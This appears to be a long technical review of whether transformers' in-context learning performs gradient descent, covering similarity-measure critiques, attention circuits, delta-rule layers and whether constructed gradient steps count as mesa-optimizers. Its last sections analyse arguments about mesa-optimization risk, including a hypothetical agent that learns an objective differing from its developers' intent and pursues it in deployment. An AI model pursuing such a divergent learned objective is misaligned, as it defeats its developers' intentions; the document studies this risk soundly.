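#### A flawed measure and a missing baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that the similarity measure can give high scores to unrelated changes. It scales every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that this original output $z$ has length 1, and that the two methods add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each of length $\sqrt3$ and perpendicular to $z$ and to each other. The new outputs have length 2, so scaling halves them, and the measured changes are

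$$\tfrac12(z+r)-z=\tfrac12(r-z),\qquad \tfrac12(z+r')-z=\tfrac12(r'-z).$$

Both changes now contain $-z/2$, and their cosine similarity is 1/4, higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues measured the 1.3-billion-parameter model without this scaling, its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure for attention patterns compared the patterns themselves, so a pattern the model already had before seeing any examples could dominate the score. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the patterns.

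They then applied the corrected measures to networks that could not have acquired in-context learning. One had random weights throughout, and another kept only the trained word embeddings and normalisation layers. The table gives averages over the five datasets on which they tested untrained networks. Its last row uses a modified form of gradient descent.

| Network | Finetuning method | Attention outputs | Attention patterns |
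|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights | Gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Gradient descent | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trained | Layer-causal gradient descent | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained networks scored as high as the trained one, so a score of this size is no evidence that pretraining taught the model to imitate finetuning. The result is less clear for attention patterns, where the trained network scored higher on average but not on every dataset.

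#### Layer-causal gradient descent

A forward pass is also unlikely to imitate ordinary finetuning, because the gradient for an early layer depends on all the later layers, while a layer in a forward pass has access only to what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues therefore designed layer-causal gradient descent, which uses the model's final read-out to turn each layer's attention output directly into a prediction of the next token, then updates that layer's weights to improve the prediction. No gradient passes between layers.

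Across all six datasets, layer-causal updates raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention patterns from 0.267 to 0.336. The scores are still low, and they may have risen for unrelated reasons, because layer-causal updates are also larger than ordinary ones. Deutch and colleagues tested only one model and regard the results as mixed.

The negative results from Deutch and colleagues concern gradient descent on the language model itself. In the constructions, gradient descent instead fits a shallow function, usually a linear one, whose gradient has a simple formula that a layer can compute without information from later layers. A model that fails to imitate finetuning could still solve small regression problems internally, and they do not try to refute this.

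### Order and output distributions

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* distinguishes two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any pretrained weights and any well-defined task. The existential hypothesis is that, for a given task, some weights make the two equivalent. The constructions support only the existential hypothesis. One counterexample would refute the universal hypothesis, but it would not show that gradient descent is absent from every model and task. The paper acknowledges that a hypothesis with some restrictions would be more reasonable.

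#### Sensitivity to order

Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before it updates the model, so their order has no effect. The researchers prompted LLaMa-7B with eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They also finetuned the model on the examples with full-batch gradient descent, SGD and Adam. Order mattered much more in the prompt than in finetuning. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same difference.

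This rules out full-batch descent on the examples as given, but not methods that process them one at a time. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, a learning rate of 0.4 and a starting weight of zero, sequential gradient descent ends at a weight of 1.92 in this order and 2.24 in the reverse order. Deutch and colleagues make the same point and note that Dai and colleagues had finetuned sequentially.

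The comparison with SGD and Adam doesn't fully answer this reply. The researchers trained for 200 passes, checking the model every 20 passes, and sensitivity to order fell as training continued. A model reads its prompt only once, so a single pass of finetuning would have been a fairer comparison.

Even full-batch gradient descent could depend on the order of the examples if it operated on internal vectors. With causal masking, the vectors for the second example can contain information about the first, so reordering the prompt can change the data for the internal regression problem.

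#### Differences in the predictions

A further experiment compared LLaMa-7B's ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning and after finetuning either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. It used four classification datasets and one to eight examples. The two methods' predictions overlapped less than predictions from the same prompt with its examples reordered. Finetuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples and took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which in-context learning matched with far fewer. On AGNews, the gap between the methods did not change significantly across four models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

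On every dataset, in-context learning with a single example was about as accurate as one of the finetuning variants, but the best-matching variant varied between datasets. The output distributions of in-context learning and finetuning still differed.

However, most pairs of models finetuned with different learning rates or for different numbers of passes also had little overlap in their likely tokens. By this standard, gradient descent would not be equivalent to gradient descent with another learning rate. The experiment shows that in-context learning does not reproduce these finetuning runs, but it does not rule out gradient descent in general.

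It also does not test the constructions directly. The researchers finetuned single value matrices, assuming that the internal regression model is stored there. But in Proposition 1 the value matrix never changes, because the layer updates the labels instead. They considered it infeasible to find the right internal model, which would mean searching an enormous number of subsets of the weights.

### How strong are the objections to the constructions?

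*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* also argues that the constructions and the experiments behind them are too different from real language models.

The objection about training data is strong. Training on regression prompts directly rewards learning from the examples and teaches the network a prompt format in which input–label pairs are followed by a query. Pretraining on text doesn't consistently do either. The 2023 study of sequence prediction did not supply ready-made pairs, but its main experiments still trained each network on a single family of dynamical systems.

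The paper also objects that the projection matrix contains $\eta/N$, so it depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when $N=0$. This objection is weaker, because a trained matrix contains fixed numbers, and with no examples the sum is empty and the layer changes nothing.

The dependence on $N$ limits how far the context can grow. In the worked example, the projection was $0.1/2=0.05$. If the prompt repeats the same two examples until there are 20, the layer adds up ten times as many terms, and the effective learning rate rises from 0.1 to 1. One step then moves the regression weight from 0 to 4, although the least-squares solution is 1.6. Beyond 16 examples, a step leaves a larger error than no step at all. This problem is specific to linear attention, since softmax coefficients add up to one however many examples there are.

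The paper also calculates that the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMa's key and query matrices to be zero, far more than actually are. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, so rank, which does not, would be a better test. For inputs of dimension $d$, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ in Proposition 1 has rank $d$. The sparsity calculation assumes $d=4{,}096$, but a head in LLaMa-7B has keys and queries with only 128 components, so its product has rank at most 128. A single head therefore could not perform the step for 4,096-dimensional inputs, whatever its sparsity, though it could for inputs of up to 128 dimensions. Low rank would not be evidence of gradient descent, because every head has it.

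The paper's last objection is that GPT-J's weights kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its in-context learning ability stayed about the same. A proof for one weight setting does not cover all these checkpoints. But infinitely many settings perform the same gradient step, and many of the changing weights may not affect in-context learning.

### Mechanisms found in language models

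#### Induction heads and function vectors

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and predicts that "B" will come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that such heads play a major role in more general in-context learning, including in large models.

Other heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find them, researchers average a head's activation over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled answers and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effect in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and that some of them do not behave like induction heads on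 repeated random text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

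Earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

Function vectors don't rule out gradient descent, because the heads could still use it to compute the task representation from the examples. In the earlier example with capitals, a gradient step could in principle have found the displacement from a country to its capital. However, a vector averaged over other prompts works even when the current examples have the wrong answers, so the later layers don't need a regression fitted to the current prompt.

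A model may also recognise a familiar task and use what it learned about that task in pretraining. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* suggests this as one reason a few examples help more in the prompt than in finetuning, citing work by Pan and colleagues that separates task recognition from task learning. Recognition probably explains most of the model's success in naming Germany's capital, but the model cannot use it to work out what an invented label means.

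#### A circuit for invented labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that require learning from the prompt itself. Each line contains a short sentence and an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The paper traces the computation in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly by copying activations between prompts that differ in only one place.

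In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes. They attend to the labels whose class matches and copy them into the prediction.

Two interventions test the effects of the stored class and the label separately. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the answer, and copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 produces 86% of this effect. Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class also changes the prediction, but mainly through the keys. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class makes almost no difference.

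Gao and Gao write that no step in this circuit resembles a gradient update. Yet a single gradient step from zero can also be described as a lookup, so finding a lookup does not rule out such a step. Their results are better evidence against several steps of gradient descent, because nothing in the circuit they describe compares current predictions with the example labels and corrects the predictions, as several steps would require.

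The circuit also combines examples differently from the construction. As the prompt gains examples, each head's total attention to matching labels stays roughly constant and is divided among more of them. This is closer to classical kernel smoothing than to the linear layer of Proposition 1.

Other parts of the circuit have no counterpart in the construction. If no label has appeared twice, the lookup heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label. Gao and Gao call the signal that controls this a gate. A separate group of about two dozen heads counteracts a bias towards the most recent label. The model shows this bias without them, which suggests one reason why the order of examples matters.

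Gao and Gao also built a three-layer transformer by hand that performs the lookup and has a gate. They note that this shows the parts are sufficient, but not that training would produce them. They then trained small transformers on a synthetic version of the task. The lookup appeared in every run they examined, but the gate appeared only when training penalised lookups on prompts without repeated labels. Under that condition, four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

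The account is incomplete even for these prompts. Only about 60% of the effect of changing a class passes through the identified lookup heads, and the formula Gao and Gao fitted to the attention weights fails on longer prompts. They mainly studied two-class problems with at most twelve examples, and did not cover instructions, long texts or many classes.

#### Which models do these findings cover?

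The comparisons with finetuning used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the GPT models of Dai and colleagues date from 2022 or earlier. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of components in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and in an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model.

The balance between mechanisms changes with model size even within this range. When the labels were ordinary words, the examples and the words' meanings had about equal influence in the smallest Qwen3 model, while the examples had more influence in the largest. Yin and Steinhardt likewise found that function-vector heads matter more in larger models. Results from LLaMa-7B or GPT-J therefore do not establish how current, much larger models learn from their prompts, and a circuit for labelling short sentences may not explain how any model learns from a long document.

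## Does a constructed gradient step count as a mesa-optimizer?

A network with hand-written weights is not a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because training did not produce it. It may still be an optimizer, depending on how strictly one reads their definition of an optimizer. A network that performs many gradient steps fits that definition fairly well, but one that takes a single step from zero fits it poorly.

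### The definition, clause by clause

The definition has three parts: an internal search, a space of candidates, and an objective, explicitly represented in the system, that scores the candidates. It concerns a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm, because the cap's designer did the searching. They admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so each part leaves room for judgment.

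"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them. That includes gradient descent, although it derives each candidate from the last and never compares two. In the running example, with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, two constructed layers move the regression weight from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, and the loss falls from 3.25 to 1.85 and then to 1.06. The second layer uses the errors left by the first, so its update depends on how good the previous candidate was. A single layer with $W_0=0$ has no previous candidate to correct, so it is hard to call it a search.

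The layer never computes the loss values 3.25 or 1.85, but this matters less than it may seem, because gradient descent needs only the slope of the loss. A regression script can find the best weight by multiplying errors by inputs for a thousand steps without ever calculating the loss. A network that divides 8 by 5 to get the least-squares weight of 1.6 does better on the objective than any number of gradient steps, but it doesn't search. A literal reading of the definition would therefore count gradient descent as an optimizer and exclude the division, even though the division gives a better result.

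The search space in Proposition 1 consists of regression weights, but the layer stores only their effect on each token's label. The construction of Akyürek and colleagues fits this part of the definition better because it copies the weight into the activations. Hubinger and colleagues define a "mesa-objective" as the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses to select between possible outputs. The loss does not match this definition, because it scores weights by their fit to the examples, whereas the network outputs a prediction for the query. With several input dimensions, many weights that give the same prediction fit the examples differently, so an output has no single score.

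The requirement of an explicit objective causes the most trouble. With $W_0=0$, the layer multiplies labels by inputs and adds up the results. The weight change of 0.4 follows from squared error, whose minimum is at 1.6. It follows just as well from the loss

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,W x_i ,$$

which has the same slope of −4 at zero but no minimum, since it keeps falling as $W$ grows. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, derive linear attention from a loss of this second kind, which comes from Hopfield networks, a classical model of associative memory. They reserve squared error for a different layer. The first author of Proposition 1 has therefore published two objectives for what is, with $W_0=0$, the same computation.

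A second constructed layer removes this ambiguity. It corrects the errors left by the first, as gradient descent on squared error would, whereas a step on the Hopfield loss would repeat the first update. The network's activations contain these errors, but no part of the network computes a score, so it is debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented".

### Can the objective be replaced?

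The argument for calling the trained one-layer network a mesa-optimizer is that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, the layer performs a step of it on a particular loss, and training produced the layer. Von Oswald and colleagues used the word in this sense.

One objection is that the layer cannot optimize anything except squared error. A general program for gradient descent accepts a loss function and computes its derivative, whereas the layer contains one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of squared error. No choice of weights would make it take a step on absolute error, because that update depends on the signs of the errors and linear attention can compute only polynomials of its input. A further part of the objection is that if a fixed formula is enough, then every program is an optimizer, since one can always invent a function that is maximized by whatever the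 program does.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss such invented functions, using the example of a bottle cap, which trivially "optimizes" an objective that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. They consider this objective neither interesting nor useful. Squared error isn't trivial in this way, because it is defined without reference to the layer and predicts behavior in untested cases: further layers will reduce the loss if the learning rate is small enough, and examples that the current guess already fits will cause no change. The triviality objection therefore doesn't apply to the stacked construction. It has more force against a single step, because an objective without a minimum predicts that step's output equally well.

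#### Ordinary training code

Requiring a replaceable objective also excludes programs that are clearly optimizers. Suppose one script trains a linear model by multiplying each error by its input, averaging the results, and subtracting a tenth of that average from the weight. A second script passes squared error to a library that derives the same update automatically. Switching to absolute error takes a one-line change in the second script but a new formula in the first. Both scripts go through the same weights on the way to the same minimum, so counting only the second as an optimizer would make the distinction depend on how easy the code is to edit.

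Replaceability is better treated as a separate property that comes in degrees. Consider a network that can take a gradient step on any of three losses, depending on a token in the prompt. From a weight of zero and with a learning rate of 0.1, the updates in the running example would be:

| Loss | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error (halved) | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.15 |
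| Largest absolute error | 0.2 |

This network can change its objective, but it consists of three fixed formulas and a switch. Anyone who denies that one fixed formula is an optimizer would have to explain why three with a switch are. A more flexible network could read a number $p$ from the prompt and use the loss $|Wx-y|^p/p$. Its update multiplies each input by $|Wx-y|^{p-1}$ and the sign of the error, so one circuit covers infinitely many losses. If $p$ were a weight instead, a researcher would have to edit the network to change the objective. There is no obvious boundary between editing one weight, which looks like redirecting an optimizer, and editing all of them, which looks like building a new one.

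The construction in Proposition 1 already has a little of this flexibility, because the prompt supplies the data in the loss, although the network's weights fix the loss's form. For example, doubling the labels in the prompt moves the best regression weight from 1.6 to 3.2 and doubles the layer's updates.

#### Goodness of fit

Another objection is that the layer, though an optimizer, is not the kind that matters. Its loss measures only how well a line fits some numbers, while much of the concern about mesa-optimizers is about objectives that score outputs by their effects on the world.

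A system that minimises a measure of fit can still be called an optimizer, since ordinary training does this and is the standard example of one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not restrict what the objective can be. They say they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world", and a regression layer gives no evidence of such optimizers. One can call the layer a mesa-optimizer without accepting most of what people associate with the term.

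### An objective built from the prompt

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes a two-step process in which a network first constructs a learning objective and then solves it. This account is stricter in one respect than the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires the objective to be present but doesn't require the network to assemble it during the forward pass. A chess program with a fixed scoring rule would meet the 2019 definition but not the two-step one.

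In the 2023 study, the networks that learned to pair neighbouring observations come closer to the two-step standard than Proposition 1, which needs observations that are already paired. But even in those networks, the early layers assemble the data for the objective. The evidence for pairing does not show that a network chose squared error over other losses to suit the sequence.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critical forum post, describes what a language model would have to do to be a clear example of such gradient descent. It would build a representation of a model and a loss from the examples in its prompt, improve that model layer by layer, run it on the question, and turn the result into text. The post's main complaint is that regression prompts skip the hard part, which is establishing which task is wanted. A list of inputs and labels makes the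 task clear, but in ordinary text, "What is the capital of Germany?" might be followed by "Berlin", another quiz question, or a rude remark about geography.

This complaint is a sound objection to extending the result to language models. The post is less convincing when it suggests that the one-layer result is almost a given because a gradient step on a linear model is just a matrix multiplication. The layer has to build the right matrix from each new set of examples, and with most weight settings it would build a useless one.

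*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) is also inconsistent about the role of training. It uses "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the mechanism was produced by training and is not inherent to the model, but a page later it describes its own hand-written weights as implementing a mesa-optimizer. Only the first usage agrees with Hubinger and colleagues. A network given the matrices of Proposition 1 by hand is identical to one that learned the same matrices in training, except for its history. That history matters to the prefix "mesa", which describes where the structure came from, but not to whether the network is an optimizer, which depends on the structure itself.

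### Layers with an inner optimizer by design

Some architectures contain an optimization step whatever their weights are. The best-known layers of this kind use the delta rule, an old method for correcting a linear model one example at a time. The layer keeps a matrix $G$ and updates it for each token with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - G_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The bracket is the error that the current matrix makes on the new pair, so the update is one gradient step on $\tfrac12\lVert v_t-Gk_t\rVert^2$ with learning rate $\beta_t$. The layer then outputs $G_tq_t$ for the query $q_t$. In DeltaNet, the basic version, training determines the keys, values, queries and learning rates. It cannot remove the error correction from the formula, but it could make the correction ineffective, for example by pushing $\beta_t$ to zero.

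Released language models use such layers widely. According to its model card, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B has 32 layers, in eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. "Gated" means that the layer can also shrink the old matrix before each update, which reduces the influence of earlier tokens. The 397-billion-parameter version repeats this pattern across 60 layers, 45 of them Gated DeltaNet, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, traces the design to Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2025.

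The mesa-layer, which solves a regression problem exactly, has a more scalable successor in *MesaNet*. Instead of correcting the matrix with one step per token, the new layer minimises the squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty. The running example shows how these layers differ when the two pairs arrive as keys and values, the state starts at zero and the first two layers use a step size of 0.1 per token:

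| Layer | Inner problem | State after both pairs | Output for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One step per token on the Hopfield loss | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| DeltaNet | One step per token on squared error | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| Mesa-layer, penalty 0.25 | Exact minimum over all tokens | 1.52 | 4.57 |

The original mesa-layer updated its solution recursively as tokens arrived. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced this update with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that can stop once the remaining error is small enough, so the layer uses more computation on harder sequences. The layer reduces to gated linear attention when it runs zero iterations. They trained models of up to a billion parameters and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text where lower is better. The models matched or beat transformers and several recurrent architectures on perplexity, but were worse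 than transformers at recalling information from the context.

This layer contains an unmistakable search, but over something unexpected. To avoid computing the regression matrix for every token, the solver looks for a transformed query $q^*$ that satisfies

$$(H_t+\Lambda)\,q^* = q_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the sum of $k_ik_i^\top$ over earlier tokens, apart from the gates, and $\Lambda$ is the penalty. The layer afterwards multiplies $q^*$ by the sum of the products $v_ik_i^\top$. In the example, $q^*=3/5.25\approx0.57$, and multiplying by 8 gives 4.57. The values, which correspond to the labels, play no part in the iterations. The output is the exact solution of a least-squares problem, yet the candidates in the search are query vectors, scored by a quadratic function of keys and query alone. Someone who applied the 2019 definition strictly would have to name that function as the layer's objective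 instead of the regression loss in the layer's derivation.

### Do these layers work as optimizers?

Test-time-training layers extend the delta rule by replacing the matrix with a small neural network. For each token or group of tokens, the layer takes a gradient step that trains this network to map keys to values, then runs it on the queries. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual description of this process as memorising the context is wrong.

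Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the inner gradient, so that every update made the inner network fit the values worse, and retrained each model from scratch. The perplexity of LaCT, a language model, improved from 16.43 to 16.19, and the accuracy of ViTTT, an image classifier, rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. Quality fell very slightly on a task of generating new views of a scene. Using the keys in place of the queries also made almost no difference. When they ran more inner steps per update in already trained models, the inner loss improved but performance on the task got worse.

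Their explanation is a theorem about inner networks whose last layer is linear and has no constant term. Let $\phi_i$ be the features that the network computes before this last layer, at step $i$, and $W_0$ the layer's initial matrix. After a series of gradient steps, the output for a query is

$$\phi_{t+1}(q_t)\Big(W_0+\sum_{i=0}^{t}\phi_i(k_i)^\top g_i\Big),$$

where vectors are rows and $g_i$ is the error signal at step $i$, multiplied by minus the learning rate. This has the form of linear attention, with features as keys and error signals as values. On this view, the inner loop is a way of mixing information between tokens, and the rest of the network learns to use whatever mixture it produces. A reversed sign is then harmless, and a different number of steps is harmful because the rest of the network never trained with it.

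Liu and colleagues also removed LaCT's special features one by one until only standard linear attention remained. Perplexity rose from 16.43 to 16.80. The best version, with a perplexity of 15.93, updated only the last layer of the inner network.

#### What the sign reversal tests

The result with the reversed gradient depends on the inner loss. Both LaCT and the relevant part of ViTTT use the negative dot product between the inner network's output and the value, which is the Hopfield loss. Reversing its sign is equivalent to replacing every value $v$ with $-v$. If the values come from a matrix multiplication, training can undo the change exactly by reversing the sign of that matrix, so the experiment was almost certain to come out as it did for such a layer. It does show that the loss specified in the design is a poor guide to what the trained layer does, since the opposite loss works equally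 well.

Reversing the sign of the update has a different effect under squared error. Suppose a layer receives the pair $(1,2)$ ten times with a step size of 0.5. The delta rule brings $G$ to 1.998, close to the correct value of 2. With the sign reversed, $G$ goes to about −113, because each update increases the error and so makes the next update larger. Changing the sign of the values turns this into +113 but does not stop the growth. Training might still adapt by using tiny step sizes or strong forgetting, but it has no simple way to cancel the reversal. Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore provide little evidence about the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen's models, even though the paper notes that DeltaNet amounts to test-time training with one linear layer and squared error.

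The theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it also covers squared error. In the DeltaNet row of the table above, the error signals before multiplication by the step size are 2 and 2.6, while the original values were 2 and 3. The second error is smaller than the second value because the update from the first pair already accounts for part of that value. Writing the result as linear attention moves this error correction into the values, where it is easy to overlook. The identity holds for all weights, like those others have used to argue that attention *is* gradient descent, so it cannot show which description fits a trained network better.

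Extra inner steps fit a layer's values more closely, but the closer fit helps only when the outer training has prepared the network for it, as in MesaNet, which learns its keys and values with the solver in place. This is stronger evidence that the layer's purpose is not to fit values as closely as possible. If it were, a closer fit should help even without that preparation. The inner loss is a means of computing something useful, and the base optimizer selects the network for its predictions, regardless of the inner loss.

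### When the designer guarantees the optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues mention two networks with built-in optimization. TreeQN, a game-playing network, performs a tree search, and Universal Planning Networks plan by gradient descent. They describe TreeQN as an optimizer by design, then ask the reader to imagine an ordinary network learning a similar algorithm. They also cite earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms, so the transformer papers did not discover learned optimization in general.

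Their definition is unclear about how to classify a trained network of this type. Read literally, it includes the network, because the base optimizer found the network and the network contains an optimizer. But every network in the search had the same inner optimizer, including the untrained one, so training did not produce it. The wording of the 2023 study excludes such cases, and the study describes DeltaNet as "hardwired" to take one gradient step per time point. Excluding them keeps the concept useful for its original purpose, which was to study when optimization appears without anyone programming it.

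The objective is harder to attribute to either the programmers or training. Hubinger and colleagues say that programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly. In a delta-rule layer, programmers specify squared error, while training determines which keys and values go into it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version of this arrangement as hard-coded optimization, where programmers supply the algorithm and the learned part of the system supplies only the objective. They suggest that this might reduce the benefit of learning a further optimizer.

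Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network, not to a part inside it. Qwen3.5 9B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers with 32 value heads each, which makes 768 small regression problems. Each has its own inner loss, defined on internal vectors, and none of these losses ranks the words the model might produce next. These optimization steps are built into the model by design, but they don't show whether the model as a whole searches for outputs that score well on any objective.

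## What can a construction add to an argument about mesa-optimization risk?

A weight construction can show that a network is able to run an optimizer, and sometimes that the optimizer is cheap. An argument that learned optimizers are dangerous needs more than that. Written out, it has six premises:

1. A network can run an optimizer in its forward pass.
2. The optimizer is cheap in parameters and depth.
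3. Training favours it over other ways of lowering the loss.
4. Its objective concerns outcomes in the world.
5. That objective differs from the one the developers intended.
6. The objective governs what the network does in deployment.

Proposition 1 proves the first premise for a gradient step on squared error, if such a step counts as an optimizer, and it supports the second premise for algorithms that need few steps. It is irrelevant to the last three. The construction's loss measures how well a line fits the numbers in a prompt, and none of its weights represents anything outside the prompt.

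An example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the last three premises. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either objective. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Training would be over, so the reward would no longer affect where the agent goes. The example holds whether or not the agent's planning resembles gradient descent.

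### When would training favour an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour an internal optimizer when a task has many different instances, because an optimizer can work out a response to each instance as it comes up. They illustrate this with a toy model that counts optimization in bits, one for every halving of the set of options. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building an internal optimizer that contributes $x$ bits to every instance, and it divides the rest among $N$ instances. Each instance then gets

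$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

Suppose $P=400$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 instances, the best choice is $x=5$, which uses 25 bits and leaves 37.5 bits of tuning per instance. With 40 instances, the best choice is $x=20$, which uses the whole budget but gives each instance 20 bits instead of the 10 it would get from tuning alone.

A construction gives some information about $f(x)$, the amount of search needed to find an optimizer. If no weights could run an optimizer, no amount of search would find one, and a construction rules that case out. If weights that work well enough make up a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all settings, a blind search can pick them out with $k$ bits of selection. But gradient descent moves through the weights in small steps, so it could need much less than this, or it might never reach them.

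Hubinger and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how easily training can find an optimizer. A local search needs a path along which performance improves nearly all the way, and they suspect that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. A gradient step is unusually easy to reach because even a very small learning rate lowers the error a little. A planner has to propose actions, predict their effects and compare the results, and there is no obvious partial version that would already improve performance. The fact that training finds a gradient step in small networks is therefore weak evidence that it would find a planner.

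Among the other biases of training, a preference for simple solutions favours optimizers, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. A penalty on computing time works against them, because a search does work during use that training could have done in advance. A transformer's fixed depth also works against them, because it strictly limits computing time.

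Depth is also the main limit on the constructions. For ten-dimensional inputs and a single label, tokens have length 11, so the four matrices of Proposition 1 contain $4\cdot 11^2=484$ numbers. The badly scaled problem that took about 690 gradient steps would need some 334,000 numbers, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters. But it would also need about 690 layers, and the largest Qwen3.5 model mentioned above has 60. Ten Newton iterations would fit, since they need two layers each, or 20 in total. Neither figure includes the layers needed to turn text into a regression problem.

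### An argument withdrawn and reinstated

One forum post shows how these results can change someone's mind and later seem less decisive. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Part of his case is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced humans who value sex for its own sake and invented contraception. Training could likewise give an AI system goals that correlate with good performance only under training conditions.

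The post argues that the analogy fails because neural networks are unlikely to contain explicit optimization algorithms. These algorithms are loops that produce a candidate, evaluate it and start again. Genes and the structures they build act repeatedly during a lifetime, so a single mutation can introduce something that repeats. A transformer, according to the post, uses each weight only once in a forward pass, so every round of a loop needs its own weights. The post argues that gradient descent is very unlikely to assemble many matching copies of a round, because it adjusts each weight to be useful given the current values of the others. The same point counts against the claim of Hubinger and colleagues that optimizers are compact. Optimizers are compact in a programming language because it has a short notation for loops, but a transformer has to store each round separately.

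The author then came across the paper by von Oswald and colleagues, concluded that it had refuted this thesis, and published the draft unfinished. The author still had other doubts about the risk argument, questioning whether an efficient expected-utility maximizer is possible and whether training would find one. An internal optimizer with a predictive objective also sounded much less dangerous to the author.

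In a later note at the top of the post, the author reverses the withdrawal. After more thought and reading another post about the paper, the author decided that a "weird variant" of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems does not refute a general claim about loops.

The construction alone could not have refuted the thesis, because the thesis is about what gradient descent finds. The relevant evidence came from the trained networks, and it is somewhat stronger than the note suggests. The variant, GD++, appeared only in networks with several layers, which had apparently learned to run several rounds of it.

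Each of these rounds lowers the loss whether or not another follows, so training can improve one layer before the next does anything useful. The rounds therefore don't require the coincidence that the post describes. An attention layer also applies the same matrices to every token, so it isn't quite true that a transformer uses each weight once. A single value matrix computes the errors on all the examples, and only successive steps need further copies.

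The post's argument is more convincing for long searches and for algorithms whose parts are useless on their own. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, two linear layers failed to learn to copy and then take a gradient step, although weights that do this exist. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* mentions another case, in which a different Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote down transformer weights that perform logical inference correctly but found that training does not reach them in practice.

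In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that inducing mesa-optimization in the systems of the time would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. Training on prompts that each pose a new regression problem is close to such a setup, so success there does not show that ordinary training would produce mesa-optimization.

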